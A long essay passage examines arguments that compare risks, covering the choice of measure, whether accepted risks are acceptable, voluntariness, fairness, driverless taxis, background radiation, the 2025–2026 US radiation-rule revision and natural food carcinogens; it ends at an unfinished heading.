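Crouch and Wilson thought deaths per ton of coal suited a national point of view, since the country needs a certain amount of it, and deaths per employee might matter more to a labor leader. Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in *Science, Values, and Risk*, use this example to argue that even choosing a measure of deaths involves judgment. They want the people affected by a decision to help define the risk as well as decide what to do about it. That would make the choice of measure fairer, but the participants would still need reasons to prefer one to another.

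The decision being made often gives a reason to choose one denominator over another. For a traveler who has to get from Chicago to Denver, rates per mile are a reasonable way to compare means of transport, because the distances are similar. Someone deciding between a vacation overseas and one at a nearby lake should compare the risks of whole trips, because the distances are very different. Hourly rates make more sense for a pilot and a truck driver who want to know whose job is more dangerous.

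It also matters who bears the risk. A health department estimating how many cancers a plant will cause in a town can multiply the average risk by the town's population. A regulator deciding whether the plant's controls protect everyone adequately also needs to know the risk to the people living closest to the plant, because their risk can be high even when the town's average is low.

Deaths per unit of output are useful for comparing options that produce the same thing, such as two coal mines, or a coal plant and a nuclear plant supplying the same electricity. Even then, analysts have to decide how much of the work behind the product to include. Fischhoff recalls that much of the acrimony over energy risks concerned how to treat the backup sources that some energy sources need. The chemical plant and the drive to the meeting have no product in common, so the manager can't compare them per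 unit of output. The obvious fallback is deaths per person per year, but that measure leaves out what anyone gets in return for the risk.

### Rankings that survive several units

A defender of comparison can reply that the choice of unit matters little when one risk is larger on every reasonable measure, and this is a good reply when the gap is very large. On Wilson's figures, smoking a pack a day carries about 26,000 times the annual risk of living at a nuclear plant's boundary. Counting years of life lost instead of deaths changed the ratio between opioids and COVID-19 by a factor of only four. No plausible weighting for age would make living by the plant riskier than smoking, and counting deaths across the whole country would widen the gap, since far more people smoke than live beside reactors.

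The United States had almost exactly as many coal miners in 2011 as in 1970, and produced much more coal. Deaths from accidents fell from 260 to 20, or from 1.80 to 0.14 per 1,000 miners and from 0.42 to 0.018 per million tons. Mining accidents became far less of a danger from both the nation's point of view and the labor leader's. But all three measures leave out black lung. In Wilson's table, an hour underground carries the same risk from black lung as three hours carry from accidents. The figures therefore can't establish that the job as a whole became safer by a similar factor.

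Vaupel applied the test more formally, using seven measures of the loss from death, including years lost before age 70, years lost before age 90, and lost earnings. Deaths before 65 accounted for between 65% and 97% of the loss, and Vaupel concluded that the message was the same whichever measure was used. Yet all seven give more weight to people who die with many years or much income ahead of them. People under 65 account for only 36% of deaths in a plain count, which is the measure most risk comparisons use.

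## From an accepted risk to an acceptable one

Suppose the manager's figures are correct and the plant is safer than the drive on every reasonable measure. The argument then depends on premise 3, that people accept the risk of driving, and premise 4, that any risk no larger than an accepted one is acceptable.

### Whether people accept the comparator

People can live with a risk without having accepted it. Most people who eat peanut butter have presumably never heard of aflatoxin, so eating it doesn't show how much cancer risk they would knowingly take for it. A commuter who lives miles from the nearest bus stop may know how dangerous the roads are and drive only because there is no other way to get to work.

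People sometimes take a risk while still trying to reduce it. US coal miners went to work in 1970 despite the high accident rate, but Congress had passed a law in 1969 to make the mines safer. A company that defended a new hazard in 1970 by comparing it with coal mining would have been citing a risk the country had already decided to reduce. Fischhoff notes that Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses the word "tolerable" for risks that people accept only until a better tradeoff turns up.

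Before treating behavior as acceptance of a risk, Fischhoff wants to know whether people are aware of the risk, how big they think it is, whether they can object, and what they get in return. He warns that a standard based on what people have been forced to put up with would carry past injustices into future rules.

Otway and Cohen (1975) point out in *Revealed Preferences* that accident statistics give the actual level of a risk but not the level that people perceived at the time. (This is J. J. Cohen, not the Bernard Cohen of the risk catalogs.) They were examining the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer whose *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) tried to infer from such statistics which risks society accepts. Starr observed that more Americans took up car travel as it became safer, until nearly everyone traveled by car and the risk was slightly below the risk of death from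 disease. He thought this probably represented a true social judgment about acceptable risk. Otway and Cohen reply that disposable income, adjusted for inflation, grew about fourfold while participation in car travel grew about sevenfold. Many people may have started driving because they could now afford a car.

A defender can avoid these problems by choosing a comparator that people clearly do accept. Parachutists, for example, accept a risk of 8 micromorts a jump. They know that jumping is dangerous, nobody makes them do it, and they could easily stop. But they accept the risk because they want to jump, and the plant's neighbors may be getting no comparable benefit. The comparators that best satisfy premise 3 therefore tend to make premise 4 hardest to believe.

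### The sheer size fallacy

In *Fallacies of risk*, the philosopher Hansson (2004) lists ten common mistakes in public debates about risk. The first, which he calls the sheer size fallacy, is to argue that because people accept X, and Y is a smaller risk than X, they should accept Y. One of his examples is the claim that people must accept a chemical exposure because it is less dangerous than lightning. Hansson objects that nobody has a choice between the two. Like Fischhoff, he thinks that people accept whole options rather than risks.

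Hansson also lists the converse fallacy of arguing that because one risk was rejected, any larger one should be too. A town that has turned down a waste dump might still sensibly accept a slightly riskier hospital incinerator if it has no other safe way to get rid of infectious waste. In *Fallacies of risk*, a blog post that reprints much of Hansson's article, Curry (2013) comments that all ten fallacies have converses.

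The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly concluded in 1988 that no fixed level of risk was acceptable in all cases. But the law made it hard for the agency to act on everything it thought relevant. According to Fischhoff, the vinyl chloride decision barred the agency from considering the cost or feasibility of compliance when it set the acceptable level, while a presidential order required cost-benefit analyses of major regulations.

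The neighbors can reject premise 4 by pointing to differences in benefits, choice, alternatives or who bears the risk, and the manager can reply to each objection.

### Different benefits

The asbestos witness's table listed chest X-rays at 41 deaths per million, nearly 180 times the figure for the school. A patient accepts an X-ray because it may show what is wrong with their lungs. The same patient would have good reason to object to an equal dose from a badly shielded machine in the office next door.

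The manager can reply that people often take larger risks for much smaller benefits. The same table lists a daily diet drink at 170 deaths per million, and the plant's products may matter far more than a sweetener. This is a good reply if the neighbors get the benefits. Even neighbors who neither work at the plant nor own shares in it might benefit. Fischhoff mentions that letting a plant run at a somewhat higher risk could encourage its owners to stay in town, invest more there and pay better wages. But he observes that the money saved by not reducing a risk typically goes directly to whoever produces the risk, so the manager would need to show that some of it reaches the neighbors.

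If people traded risk for benefit at a steady rate, the manager could correct the comparison for the difference in benefits. Starr proposed such a rate, with the accepted risk rising roughly as the cube of the benefit, so that people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. His evidence included accident rates among miners, which seemed to rise as the cube of their wages.

Otway and Cohen object that most of a miner's wage is pay for ordinary work. When they subtracted $2 an hour for that and treated the rest as compensation for danger, doubling the compensation went with about twice the risk instead of eight times. They also found that large coal mines generally paid more than small ones, although small mines had more accidents. In 1971, another pair of researchers added other mining industries and several states to Starr's data and concluded that the evidence didn't justify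 inferring any relationship between risk and compensation. The manager therefore has no reliable rate for trading one against the other.

### Voluntariness and control

A neighbor who rides a motorcycle for fun can object to the plant without being a hypocrite. The neighbor chose to ride, and can slow down or sell the bike, but can't reduce the plant's emissions and would have to move to avoid them. Fischhoff cites psychological studies in which laypeople wanted greater benefits from a technology when they had no choice about its risks than when they did.

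The manager's best reply is that lack of consent alone can't rule out a risk. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, believes that people have a right not to be put at risk by others unless something overrides that right. But he concedes that if everyone's actual consent were necessary, each resident of a town could forbid all the others to drive or to heat their houses with coal. So lack of consent has to be weighed against other considerations, and a large enough difference in size between the risks might outweigh it.

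Starr wrote that the public seems willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. In the invented example used earlier, a neighbor who drives every day takes on 73 micromorts a year from driving and 0.1 from the plant, a ratio of 730. If driving is voluntary, the plant is too dangerous if the factor is 1,000 but easily acceptable if it is 100.

The figure of 1,000 came from a graph of risk against benefit, on which Starr drew separate curves for voluntary and involuntary activities. On both curves, risk rose as the cube of benefit, so they differed by the same factor at every level of benefit. Otway and Cohen fitted new curves to the same data and found that voluntary risk rose as benefit to the power of 1.8. The involuntary curve rested on four points, for motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards, and Starr had placed natural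 hazards arbitrarily because they have no benefit. Without that point, involuntary risk rose as roughly the sixth power of benefit.

The curves differ enough to cross, so no single ratio describes the gap between them. If the ratio were 1,000 at one level of benefit, doubling the benefit would reduce it to about 54, and doubling it again would reduce the ratio to 3. Otway and Cohen didn't trust their own curves either, because moving a single point could change them drastically.

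The points themselves were uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person by estimating how much national output would fall without it. Otway and Cohen used the output of the utilities that supply it and got only about $100. Under Starr's cube rule, a tenfold drop in benefit reduces the risk people will accept a thousandfold, so for electricity this one change could close the entire gap.

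Otway and Cohen agree that choice and personal control matter to people, but they consider any numerical ratio drawn from these data speculative. They add that Starr included proper caveats, which people citing the work often left out. Otway was harsher about the whole field in a 1986 speech, calling acceptable risk "a numbers game," as quoted by the lawyer Baram in *Use of Comparative Risk Methods in Regulatory and Common Law* (1987).

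If Starr is right to classify motor vehicles as an involuntary risk, the factor of 1,000 doesn't apply to the comparison between the plant and the drive, which helps the manager. But then the neighbors never really chose the risk of driving, so it is harder to argue that they accept it.

### Safer alternatives

Chlorine in tap water forms small amounts of chloroform, a weak carcinogen. An article on the economics site Econlib compares the resulting cancer risk with the risk of being killed by lightning. That comparison may reassure someone who drinks the water, but it doesn't help a water company decide how to disinfect it. The company needs to know how chlorine compares with alternatives such as ozone, and how many people would catch typhoid if the water weren't disinfected. Hansson similarly argues that officials should compare a pesticide with other pesticides and with ways of doing without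 pesticides.

The manager can reply that a safer option nearly always exists at some price, and that if this made a risk unacceptable, nobody could ever stop adding filters. Regulators do need a stopping point, and a comparison with everyday risks would provide one, but they can also base it on the cost of further improvements. Fischhoff suggests that even after a technology has passed as acceptable, its owners might have to add any safety measure that is cost-effective enough, such as one that reduces radiation exposure for less than $1,000 per person-rem. (A person-rem is one rem, a unit of radiation dose, received by one person.) The size of the technology's risk still matters under this rule, because it limits how much a measure can achieve, but the risk of driving is irrelevant.

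The manager might also say that some risks are too small to justify studying the alternatives. This is reasonable for one tiny risk, though many tiny risks may add up. Fischhoff would ask citizens which risks they are willing to ignore without compensation, instead of inferring the answer from the risks they already seem to ignore.

### Who gets the benefits and who bears the risk

A comparison of average risks leaves out who gains and who loses. In one of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in the machine room of a chemical factory, and only one person on hand can repair the leak. The repairman would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion just after finishing the job. The alternative is to release the gas outside, which would give each of 10,000 people nearby a 0.1% chance of being killed. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and ten if the gas is released, so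 anyone who simply minimizes expected deaths must send the repairman in. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to do so, because it would be unfair to the repairman and violate their rights.

Ten expected deaths is a lot to accept for the sake of fairness to one person, and many people would probably disagree with Hansson about this case. But the case does show that the option with the smallest total risk can impose an enormous risk on one person. The family by the plant's fence is in a much milder version of the repairman's position, since the plant could be good for the country and bad for them.

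Fischhoff's test, that a technology must offer every member of society an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, would protect the family. One objection is that it would also block almost everything, since someone always loses. People who knew that a project needed their consent could also hold out for most of its profits. Fischhoff accepts this, so he would not give each citizen a veto. Instead, panels of ordinary citizens, somewhat like juries, would decide in general terms what compensation a person with reasonable attitudes to risk would want. Regulators would apply the panels' decisions to each technology, and its owners could meet the standard by reducing the risk or increasing the benefits to the people who bear it. He compares this to eminent domain, under which a government may take land for a road if it pays the owner a fair price.

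Poor communities may accept less compensation for a risk, so a company could satisfy the test most cheaply by putting every dangerous plant in a poor town. Fischhoff suggests that an agency might require a "poverty premium," meaning higher compensation for risks in poorer places.

Hansson also starts from the individual but reaches a different test. If each exposure had to benefit the person exposed, nearly all traffic would have to stop, since a stranger's driving endangers me and does me no good. We can allow driving because I may expose the stranger to the same risk in return. Hansson extends this to exchanges of different risks. I may live near a factory whose product I never use, while someone far away lives near one that makes something I do use. He finally proposes allowing a risk only if it belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person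 exposed. He added the equity requirement because otherwise a society could give all its dangerous jobs to a lower class only marginally better off than it would be outside society.

Fischhoff would have each technology satisfy the people it endangers, while Hansson lets the benefits of one technology make up for the risks of another. Hansson's version is more workable, and it gives the manager a better case, since the neighbors do benefit from plants in other towns. Its fairness to them depends on whether the gains and losses even out. Fischhoff thinks even a mildly cynical view of how society distributes its wealth is enough to make one fear that some people will routinely lose. A family that lives beside a plant because it can't afford to live anywhere else has good reason to fear this.

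### The argument from consistency

Bernard Cohen and Richard Wilson could accept much of this and still insist that relative size matters. Society has limited money and attention, and if it spends them on small risks, larger ones go on killing people who could have been saved. The size of a risk also limits how much anyone can gain by reducing it. On Cohen's 1991 figures, all the radioactivity released by nuclear power shortens life by 0.04 days. In the 1979 catalog, home smoke alarms lengthen it by 10 days. Eliminating the nuclear risk completely would therefore do 1/250 as much good as smoke alarms, so it would be better value only if it cost less than 1/250 as much.

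The objections about voluntariness and distribution don't easily defeat this argument. People who die in house fires didn't choose to, either. A critic might give extra weight to radiation deaths because the victims had no say, but to reverse the ranking, each day of life lost to radiation would have to count for more than 250 days lost to fire. I can't see a good reason for a weight that large.

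But this argument is about priorities and doesn't show that the smaller risk is acceptable. A police department can sensibly investigate murders before burglaries without implying that burglary is acceptable. Baram makes the same distinction in law, separating an agency's choice of which hazards to regulate from its decision about how strictly to control them.

A small risk may also be cheap to remove. Suppose the plant's emissions give each of 50,000 neighbors a risk of 0.1 micromorts a year, or one death among them every 200 years. A $10,000 filter that lasts 20 years and removes the whole risk would prevent a tenth of a death, which is $100,000 per death prevented. US regulators routinely require measures that cost many times more per death prevented. The neighbors could be right to demand the filter even though driving is hundreds of times more dangerous than the emissions.

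Consistency also doesn't determine which of two conflicting judgments should change. Baram notes that US agencies have given workers and nearby residents different levels of protection from airborne lead. Regulators could remove the difference by protecting the workers more or the residents less. Baram also reports that industry advocates have used risk comparisons in hearings to argue that regulators should be no stricter with their products than with other risks people tolerate. The same comparisons could support stricter control of the other risks.

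### Driverless and human-driven cars

Premise 4 is much more plausible when the risk is compared with that of another way to get the same benefit for the same people. For example, a passenger crossing town can take a taxi with or without a human driver. Either taxi would make the same trip on the same streets, among the same pedestrians. If the driverless taxi is safer and equally good in other respects, the passenger has a strong reason to prefer it.

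This reasoning doesn't depend on premise 3. Even if the passenger thinks human driving is unacceptably dangerous, the safer taxi is still the better of the two. But the comparison can't show that the driverless taxi is acceptable in the sense used here, because a third option, such as a train, might be better than both.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, publishes comparisons between its cars' crash rates and those of human drivers. Suppose a company like this reported that, over 250 million miles, its cars were in 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been (both figures are invented). That would be far better evidence about a choice people actually face than any comparison with the risks of peanut butter or lightning.

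It would still be the company's own analysis, and it would cover injury crashes rather than deaths, which are much rarer. A little over one person dies for every 100 million miles that Americans drive, so human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same distance, too few to measure a difference in death rates precisely. The human average presumably also includes people who are drunk or exhausted. A careful, sober driver who switches to a driverless taxi may gain much less than 80%, and someone who would otherwise have taken the bus may gain nothing.

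Cars with a good average may also handle some unusual situations badly. If they had driven most of their miles on city streets, for instance, the average would be little evidence of how they handle freeway construction. A regulator who found that they handled it badly could reasonably allow them on city streets but keep them off freeways until the company fixed the problem, since each is a separate decision with its own alternatives.

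The benefits and risks still fall partly on different people. Taxi drivers may lose their jobs, and pedestrians who never use the service have to share the streets with driverless cars. Those pedestrians already faced human drivers, so they benefit too if the new cars hit fewer of them, but the figure for all injury crashes doesn't establish that. Cheap driverless taxis might also encourage people to travel more. With 80% fewer injury crashes per mile, however, people would have to travel five times as far to have as many crashes as before.

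## Natural background radiation as a benchmark for radiation doses

People use natural benchmarks more often for radiation than for almost any other hazard. Instruments can measure the natural dose, and it varies from place to place without obvious effect on health. A company or regulator can therefore describe a new dose as a fraction of the natural one, and often concludes that a small fraction is acceptable.

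The sievert is a unit of dose that accounts for how much harm different kinds of radiation do to different organs. US regulators mostly use an older unit, the rem. One millisievert (mSv) equals 100 millirem (mrem).

Natural radiation reaches people in four main ways. Cosmic rays arrive from space, and people at high altitude get more of them because there is less air overhead. Rock and soil give off gamma rays. Food contains radioactive potassium and traces of other radioactive elements. People breathe in radon at home. The table gives average yearly doses in mSv, from a 2008 world estimate by the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation and a 2009 United States estimate by the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements.

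| Source | World | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Radon and similar gases | 1.26 | 2.28 |
| Rock and soil | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Cosmic rays | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Food and the body's own potassium | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Total | 2.42 | 3.11 |

The UN committee put the usual range of natural background doses at 1 to 13 mSv a year. Some places are well above the average because of their geology, such as parts of the coast of Kerala, in southern India, where the sand contains thorium. A dose chart from NAYGN (2007), an association of young people in the nuclear industry, lists Kerala's natural background at 1,100 mrem (11 mSv) a year. It also lists 380 mrem for the crew of a transcontinental jet and 100 mrem for someone with a plutonium-powered pacemaker. A plant worker who gets 200 mrem a year can see from the chart that people in Kerala get more than five times as much.

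### The linear no-threshold model

High doses of radiation clearly cause cancer. Among Japanese survivors of the atomic bombs, the added risk was proportional to dose down to about 100 mSv. Below that, ordinary variation in cancer rates increasingly hides any effect. The linear no-threshold model assumes that the added risk remains proportional to dose all the way down to zero. The added lifetime risk is then k × D, where k is the risk per sievert and D is the dose in sieverts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's July 2026 proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, uses a k of 5% per sievert for fatal cancer, so a dose of 1 mSv adds a risk of 1 in 20,000.

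Under the linear no-threshold model, the risk from an added dose doesn't depend on a person's natural background dose, which makes background awkward to use as a benchmark. If a person's natural dose is B and a power plant adds D, the risk rises from k × B to k × (B + D), where k is the risk per unit of dose. The increase is k × D, whatever the value of B. The same dose from the plant therefore adds as much risk for someone in Kerala as for someone with a third of Kerala's background.

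If radiation does no harm below some threshold, a new dose is harmless as long as it and the natural background dose together stay under that threshold. Background then matters, but not in the way the benchmark requires, because people with a high natural dose have less margin left and should get less from the plant, not more.

Some scientists think low doses are good for people, an idea called hormesis. In 2015 the commission received three petitions asking it to abandon the linear model, partly on these grounds. It denied them in 2021, finding no compelling evidence that hormesis was a valid basis for protection rules. The 2026 proposal is more critical of the linear model. It points out that cells repair damaged DNA and may adapt to low doses, and that the margin of error at such doses includes no harm. But it concludes that no alternative model has enough scientific support to replace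 the linear one. It also cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that a threshold for cancer, if one exists, is no higher than 10 mSv.

### Adler and Weinberg's proposal

In 1978 H. I. Adler and Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who had directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, proposed basing radiation limits on the variation in natural radiation. They reasoned that a small addition to the natural dose should be tolerable, because nobody had found that people were less healthy where natural radiation was somewhat higher. They defined "small" as the standard deviation of the natural dose, which measures how far people's doses typically lie from the average. For cosmic rays and radiation from the ground, this was about 20 millirads a year. A rad measures the energy that the body absorbs, and for gamma rays it is practically the same as a rem, so the proposed limit was about 0.2 mSv a year.

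The proposal is attractive because a regulator can apply it without knowing how many cancers a given dose causes, which was disputed then and still is. It also permits only the kind of change in dose that people experience when they move to another part of the country, and hardly anyone asks about radiation before moving.

Adler and Weinberg's limit of 0.2 mSv a year adds up to 14 mSv over a 70-year life. In 1977 the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose advice most countries follow, assumed a fatal cancer risk of about 1 in 100,000 per millisievert, according to the National Academies' *Basic Approaches to Regulating Radiation Exposures of the Public*. On that assumption, the lifetime risk from the limit was 1.4 in 10,000. In 2007 the ICRP used a factor of 5.5% per sievert, which makes the risk 7.7 in 10,000. The newer factor also gives some weight to nonfatal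 cancers, but the US commission's 5% per sievert for fatal cancer still makes the risk 7 in 10,000.

The estimated harm therefore grew about fivefold while the limit stayed the same. A regulator who had instead fixed the risk at 1.4 in 10,000 would have had to cut the permitted dose from 20 mrem a year to 4. Engineers might prefer a limit tied to natural background because they could design a plant without worrying that the next risk estimate would change the rules. But such a limit would also have stayed the same if scientists had found radiation to be a hundred times more dangerous than they thought.

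The figure of 20 millirads also depends on leaving out radon, which varies enormously from house to house. Including it would make the standard deviation much larger, and with it the dose considered tolerable. A country with uniform geology would get a stricter limit than one with varied geology, even though its people are no more sensitive to radiation. Natural variation also gives no reason to allow one standard deviation rather than two, or a tenth of one.

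### Evidence from Kerala and from nuclear workers

Adler and Weinberg treat background radiation as evidence, but harm from such small doses would be very hard to detect. About 20% of Americans die of cancer. By the US commission's risk factor, an extra 14 mSv over a lifetime would raise that share to 20.07%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need to follow two groups of about five million people each until everyone in them had died.

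Even then, the groups would have to be alike in every other way. People in Colorado get more cosmic radiation than most Americans and have lower cancer rates, but they also smoke less. Finding no correlation between background radiation and cancer across ordinary places is therefore very weak evidence that small doses are harmless.

Kerala offers a better test because the doses are much higher. In 2009, Raghu Ram Nair and colleagues reported 1,379 cases of cancer among 69,958 residents followed for an average of 10.5 years. They compared people with higher and lower doses, allowing for smoking, age and social differences. Cancer other than leukemia was 13% less common for each additional sievert, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 58% less to 46% more. They concluded that the risk at low doses was unlikely to be substantially greater than scientists already believed, which does not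 mean that it was zero.

Studies of nuclear workers point the other way. In 2023 the researchers behind INWORKS, a study of 309,932 workers in France, Britain and the United States, reported that deaths from solid cancers (all those except blood cancers and the like) rose by 52% per sievert, with a 90% confidence interval from 27% to 77%. Most of the workers had received their doses gradually, as people do from background, and the average was only about 20 mSv. The increase was still statistically significant when the researchers looked only at doses below 100 mSv. They had no direct records of smoking for most workers, but leaving out lung cancer made only a modest difference. (Both studies measured doses in grays, which are equivalent to sieverts for gamma rays.)

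If 20% of people die of cancer anyway, the official risk factor of 5% per sievert is roughly a 25% relative increase per sievert. This is well inside the range from the Kerala study and just below the range from the worker study. The Kerala results are therefore compatible with the linear model as regulators use it, although people often cite them as showing that high background radiation is harmless. The worker study suggests that the official factor may be too low. These comparisons are only approximate, because the Kerala study counted new cancer cases and the worker study counted deaths.

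Both studies are relevant to a claim by Idaho National Laboratory, a US government center for nuclear research. Nuclear News' *INL makes a case for eliminating ALARA and setting higher dose limits* (2025) quotes the laboratory's report, which claims that studies have "consistently failed to demonstrate statistically significant health effects" below 10,000 mrem (100 mSv) when people receive the dose slowly. The INWORKS researchers did find a significant increase in that range.

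The evidence of harm is also much better for radon than for the rest of background radiation. Researchers have found more lung cancer among people with more radon in their homes, and the Environmental Protection Agency attributes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States to radon. The claim that no one has detected harm from natural radiation must therefore exclude radon, which makes up nearly three-quarters of the average American's natural dose.

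### Background as a norm

A defender could concede that background radiation causes cancer and still argue that a dose no larger than background is acceptable. Using the commission's factor, 3.11 mSv a year for 70 years gives a lifetime risk of about 1.1%. About three million Americans die each year, so natural radiation would cause about 30,000 of those deaths. That makes background seem more like a public health problem that is mostly hard to avoid than a safe level. People do reduce the part they can control, by ventilating houses with high levels of radon.

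One of the three objections to natural standards in Fischhoff and colleagues' 1980 guide is that new exposures add to natural ones instead of replacing them. A plant that gives its neighbors a dose equal to background doubles their total dose, and a second such plant would bring it to three times background. A limit for each source therefore can't protect people unless someone also tracks the total.

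Another objection is that natural standards don't allow for trade-offs between risk and benefit. A hospital scan can easily exceed a year's background dose and still be well worth having. The National Academies note that the commission bans radioactive materials in toys and costume jewelry, however small the dose, because they serve no useful purpose there. Adler and Weinberg's limit would allow jewelry with a small enough dose, but it would forbid the scan if it applied to medicine.

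The last objection is that many hazards have no natural level. A newly invented solvent has a natural concentration of zero, so a strict natural standard would ban it even if it were safer than the solvents it replaced, while a lax one would set no limit on it. Radiation does not have this problem because gamma rays from a reactor do the same kind of damage as those from granite, but this difference makes radiation a poor model for chemicals in general.

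One popular natural benchmark is the dose from eating a banana. Bananas contain potassium, a little of which is radioactive, and eating one supposedly gives a dose of about 0.1 microsieverts (0.0001 millisieverts). At that rate, a year of average world background radiation equals about 24,000 bananas. Someone who hears that a leak from a nuclear plant gave each neighbor "two bananas' worth" of radiation learns that the dose was tiny, which is useful if the figure is right.

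But the comparison fails as a claim about added dose, because the body excretes excess potassium and keeps its level nearly constant. Eating two bananas therefore adds almost nothing to the neighbor's dose, whereas the equivalent dose from the plant is a real addition. The comparison is also useful only for small doses. The 1 mSv that regulators allow members of the public each year equals 10,000 bananas, a number few people would know how to interpret.

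### How public dose limits use background

The limit of 1 mSv a year began as a comparison with everyday risks. According to the National Academies, the ICRP reviewed the involuntary risks that people accepted in ordinary life and judged in 1977 that radiation should add no more than about 1 in 1,000 to a person's lifetime risk of death. At a risk of 1 in 100,000 per millisievert, 1 mSv a year for 70 years adds 7 in 10,000, just within that target. However, the ICRP's formal limit in 1977 was 5 mSv a year, according to a summary by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and fell to 1 mSv in its next full set of recommendations in 1991. The United States adopted the lower figure that year.

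By then scientists thought radiation was several times more dangerous. On the 5% factor, the same 1 mSv a year carries a lifetime risk of 3.5 in 1,000, more than three times the original target. The ICRP defended not cutting the limit below 1 mSv partly by appealing to background radiation. It reasoned that although the natural risk might be unwelcome, its variation from place to place "can hardly be called unacceptable." On this reasoning, regulators would be unreasonable to demand that doses from all artificial sources together stay far below that variation. The comparison excludes radon. Without radon, the world average background dose is about 1.2 mSv a year, close to the limit.

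The ICRP relied less on natural background than Adler and Weinberg did, using it to check whether a limit was sensible rather than to derive the whole standard. It also recommended that exposures do more good than harm, and that companies keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). The National Academies stress that meeting the 1 mSv limit is not enough by itself, and that ALARA often provides most of the public's protection.

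Regulators sometimes have to take natural levels into account simply to make a limit enforceable. The US limits for radium in soil at old uranium mills had to be well above the natural amount in the local soil, because inspectors could not otherwise distinguish the mill's radium from natural radium. Setting a limit this way doesn't imply that the natural amount is safe.

The Health Physics Society, a professional body for radiation safety specialists, went further in 2003, recommending that regulators accept 1 mSv a year above natural background. It argued that any harm at this dose is either nonexistent or too small to observe. The society objects to calculating risks for such doses at all. It had also criticized the Environmental Protection Agency for preferring a limit of 15 mrem a year from a single cleanup site to the commission's 25, a difference it did not consider significant. The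 difference may well be insignificant for one person living near one site. But by Wilson's estimate, epidemiologists also cannot in practice detect a risk of 3.5 in 1,000, which is many times larger than the risks that US agencies routinely regulate in chemicals.

### The US revision of 2025 and 2026

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA, and to consider fixed limits in their place. That July, Wagner, Kanter and colleagues (2025) recommended in the Idaho report, *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards for Workers and the Public*, that the workers' limit stay at 5,000 mrem a year but that ALARA no longer apply to doses below it. They also suggested raising the public limit, which the commission says was partly to increase public acceptance of radiation. The law firm Pillsbury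 notes that the Department of Energy dropped ALARA in January 2026.

The commission announced its own proposal on July 1, 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig gives August 31 as the deadline for comments. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reported in July that the commission expected to finish the rule "in the coming months." *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) described the commission in late August as still preparing to do so.

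The proposal keeps the linear relation between dose and risk and the public limit of 100 mrem (1 mSv) a year. It removes ALARA, which the commission says had come to mean that companies were expected to take any available step to reduce doses, reasonable or not. Instead, companies would have to take specified precautions as doses approach the limits. They could also apply for a higher public limit case by case, without the present ceiling of 500 mrem. The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that it was "just removing the ambiguity" and not lowering the standard.

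The Nuclear Regulatory Commission cites natural background radiation in defending a looser limit on radioactive emissions, which would rise from 10 to 25 mrem a year. Using the 5% factor, it calculates that a person exposed at the new limit for 70 years would have about a 0.09 in 100 risk of fatal cancer, up from 0.04 in 100 at the 10 mrem limit. It compares these figures with the Environmental Protection Agency's estimate that natural radiation, including radon, carries a maximum lifetime risk of about 1 in 100, and with the 20 in 100 people who die of cancer from all causes.

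The arithmetic is right, but most of the 1 in 100 comes from radon, which the Environmental Protection Agency urges people to remove from their homes. The commission is therefore comparing its limit with a risk that the government is trying to reduce. The limit also looks stricter in this comparison than it does beside other rules. According to the National Academies, the existing standards for radioactive emissions aimed to keep the risk to the most exposed person to about 1 in 10,000. At 25 mrem a year, that risk would be nearly 9 in 10,000.

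The commission also argues from evidence that the linear model may exaggerate the harm at low doses and that earlier regulators gave this uncertainty too little weight. If the model does exaggerate the harm, the true risk at 25 mrem is below 0.09 in 100, but the risk from background is lower too, and by the same proportion if k is simply too high. The plant's dose would still be about a twelfth of the average American's natural dose. So the argument about uncertainty, if it succeeds, doesn't depend on the comparison with natural background.

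The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Edwin Lyman, a critic of the proposal, singled out the increase from 10 to 25 mrem and said the commission should improve ALARA rather than eliminate it. His objection to the increase concerns the dose that a plant adds, and under the linear model the risk from that added dose is the same whatever the background level. According to the same article, a typical chest X-ray delivers 10 mrem, so the new limit would allow the equivalent of two and a half X-rays a year. The commission replies that actual doses would be far lower, because the calculation assumes someone living at the plant's boundary. That is a good reason to expect that few people would ever receive 25 mrem, but it does not justify raising the limit.

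The proposal also contains a better test than comparison with background radiation. Planned guidance would let companies reject a protective measure if it cost more than $5,200, in 2014 dollars, for each person-rem it prevented. This resembles the cutoff that Fischhoff suggested, and it gives companies the stopping point that the commission says ALARA lacked. But the guidance wouldn't require any such analysis for public doses projected to stay below 25 mrem a year. Suppose a filter that cost $5,000 a year to run would spare each of 1,000 neighbors 10 mrem a year. The commission would value that reduction of 10 person-rem at $52,000 a year. If the neighbors' doses were already below 25 mrem a year, the plant still would not have to consider the filter.

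## Natural and synthetic carcinogens in food

Unlike gamma rays from granite and from a reactor, chemicals that cause cancer in rodents differ in potency, by a factor of more than ten million. Comparing synthetic and natural chemicals therefore requires accounting for potency as well as dose. Bruce Ames, a biochemist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Lois Gold, of the nearby Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, spent years making this comparison and concluded that pesticide residues in food deserved much less attention than they were getting.

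### The pesticides that plants make

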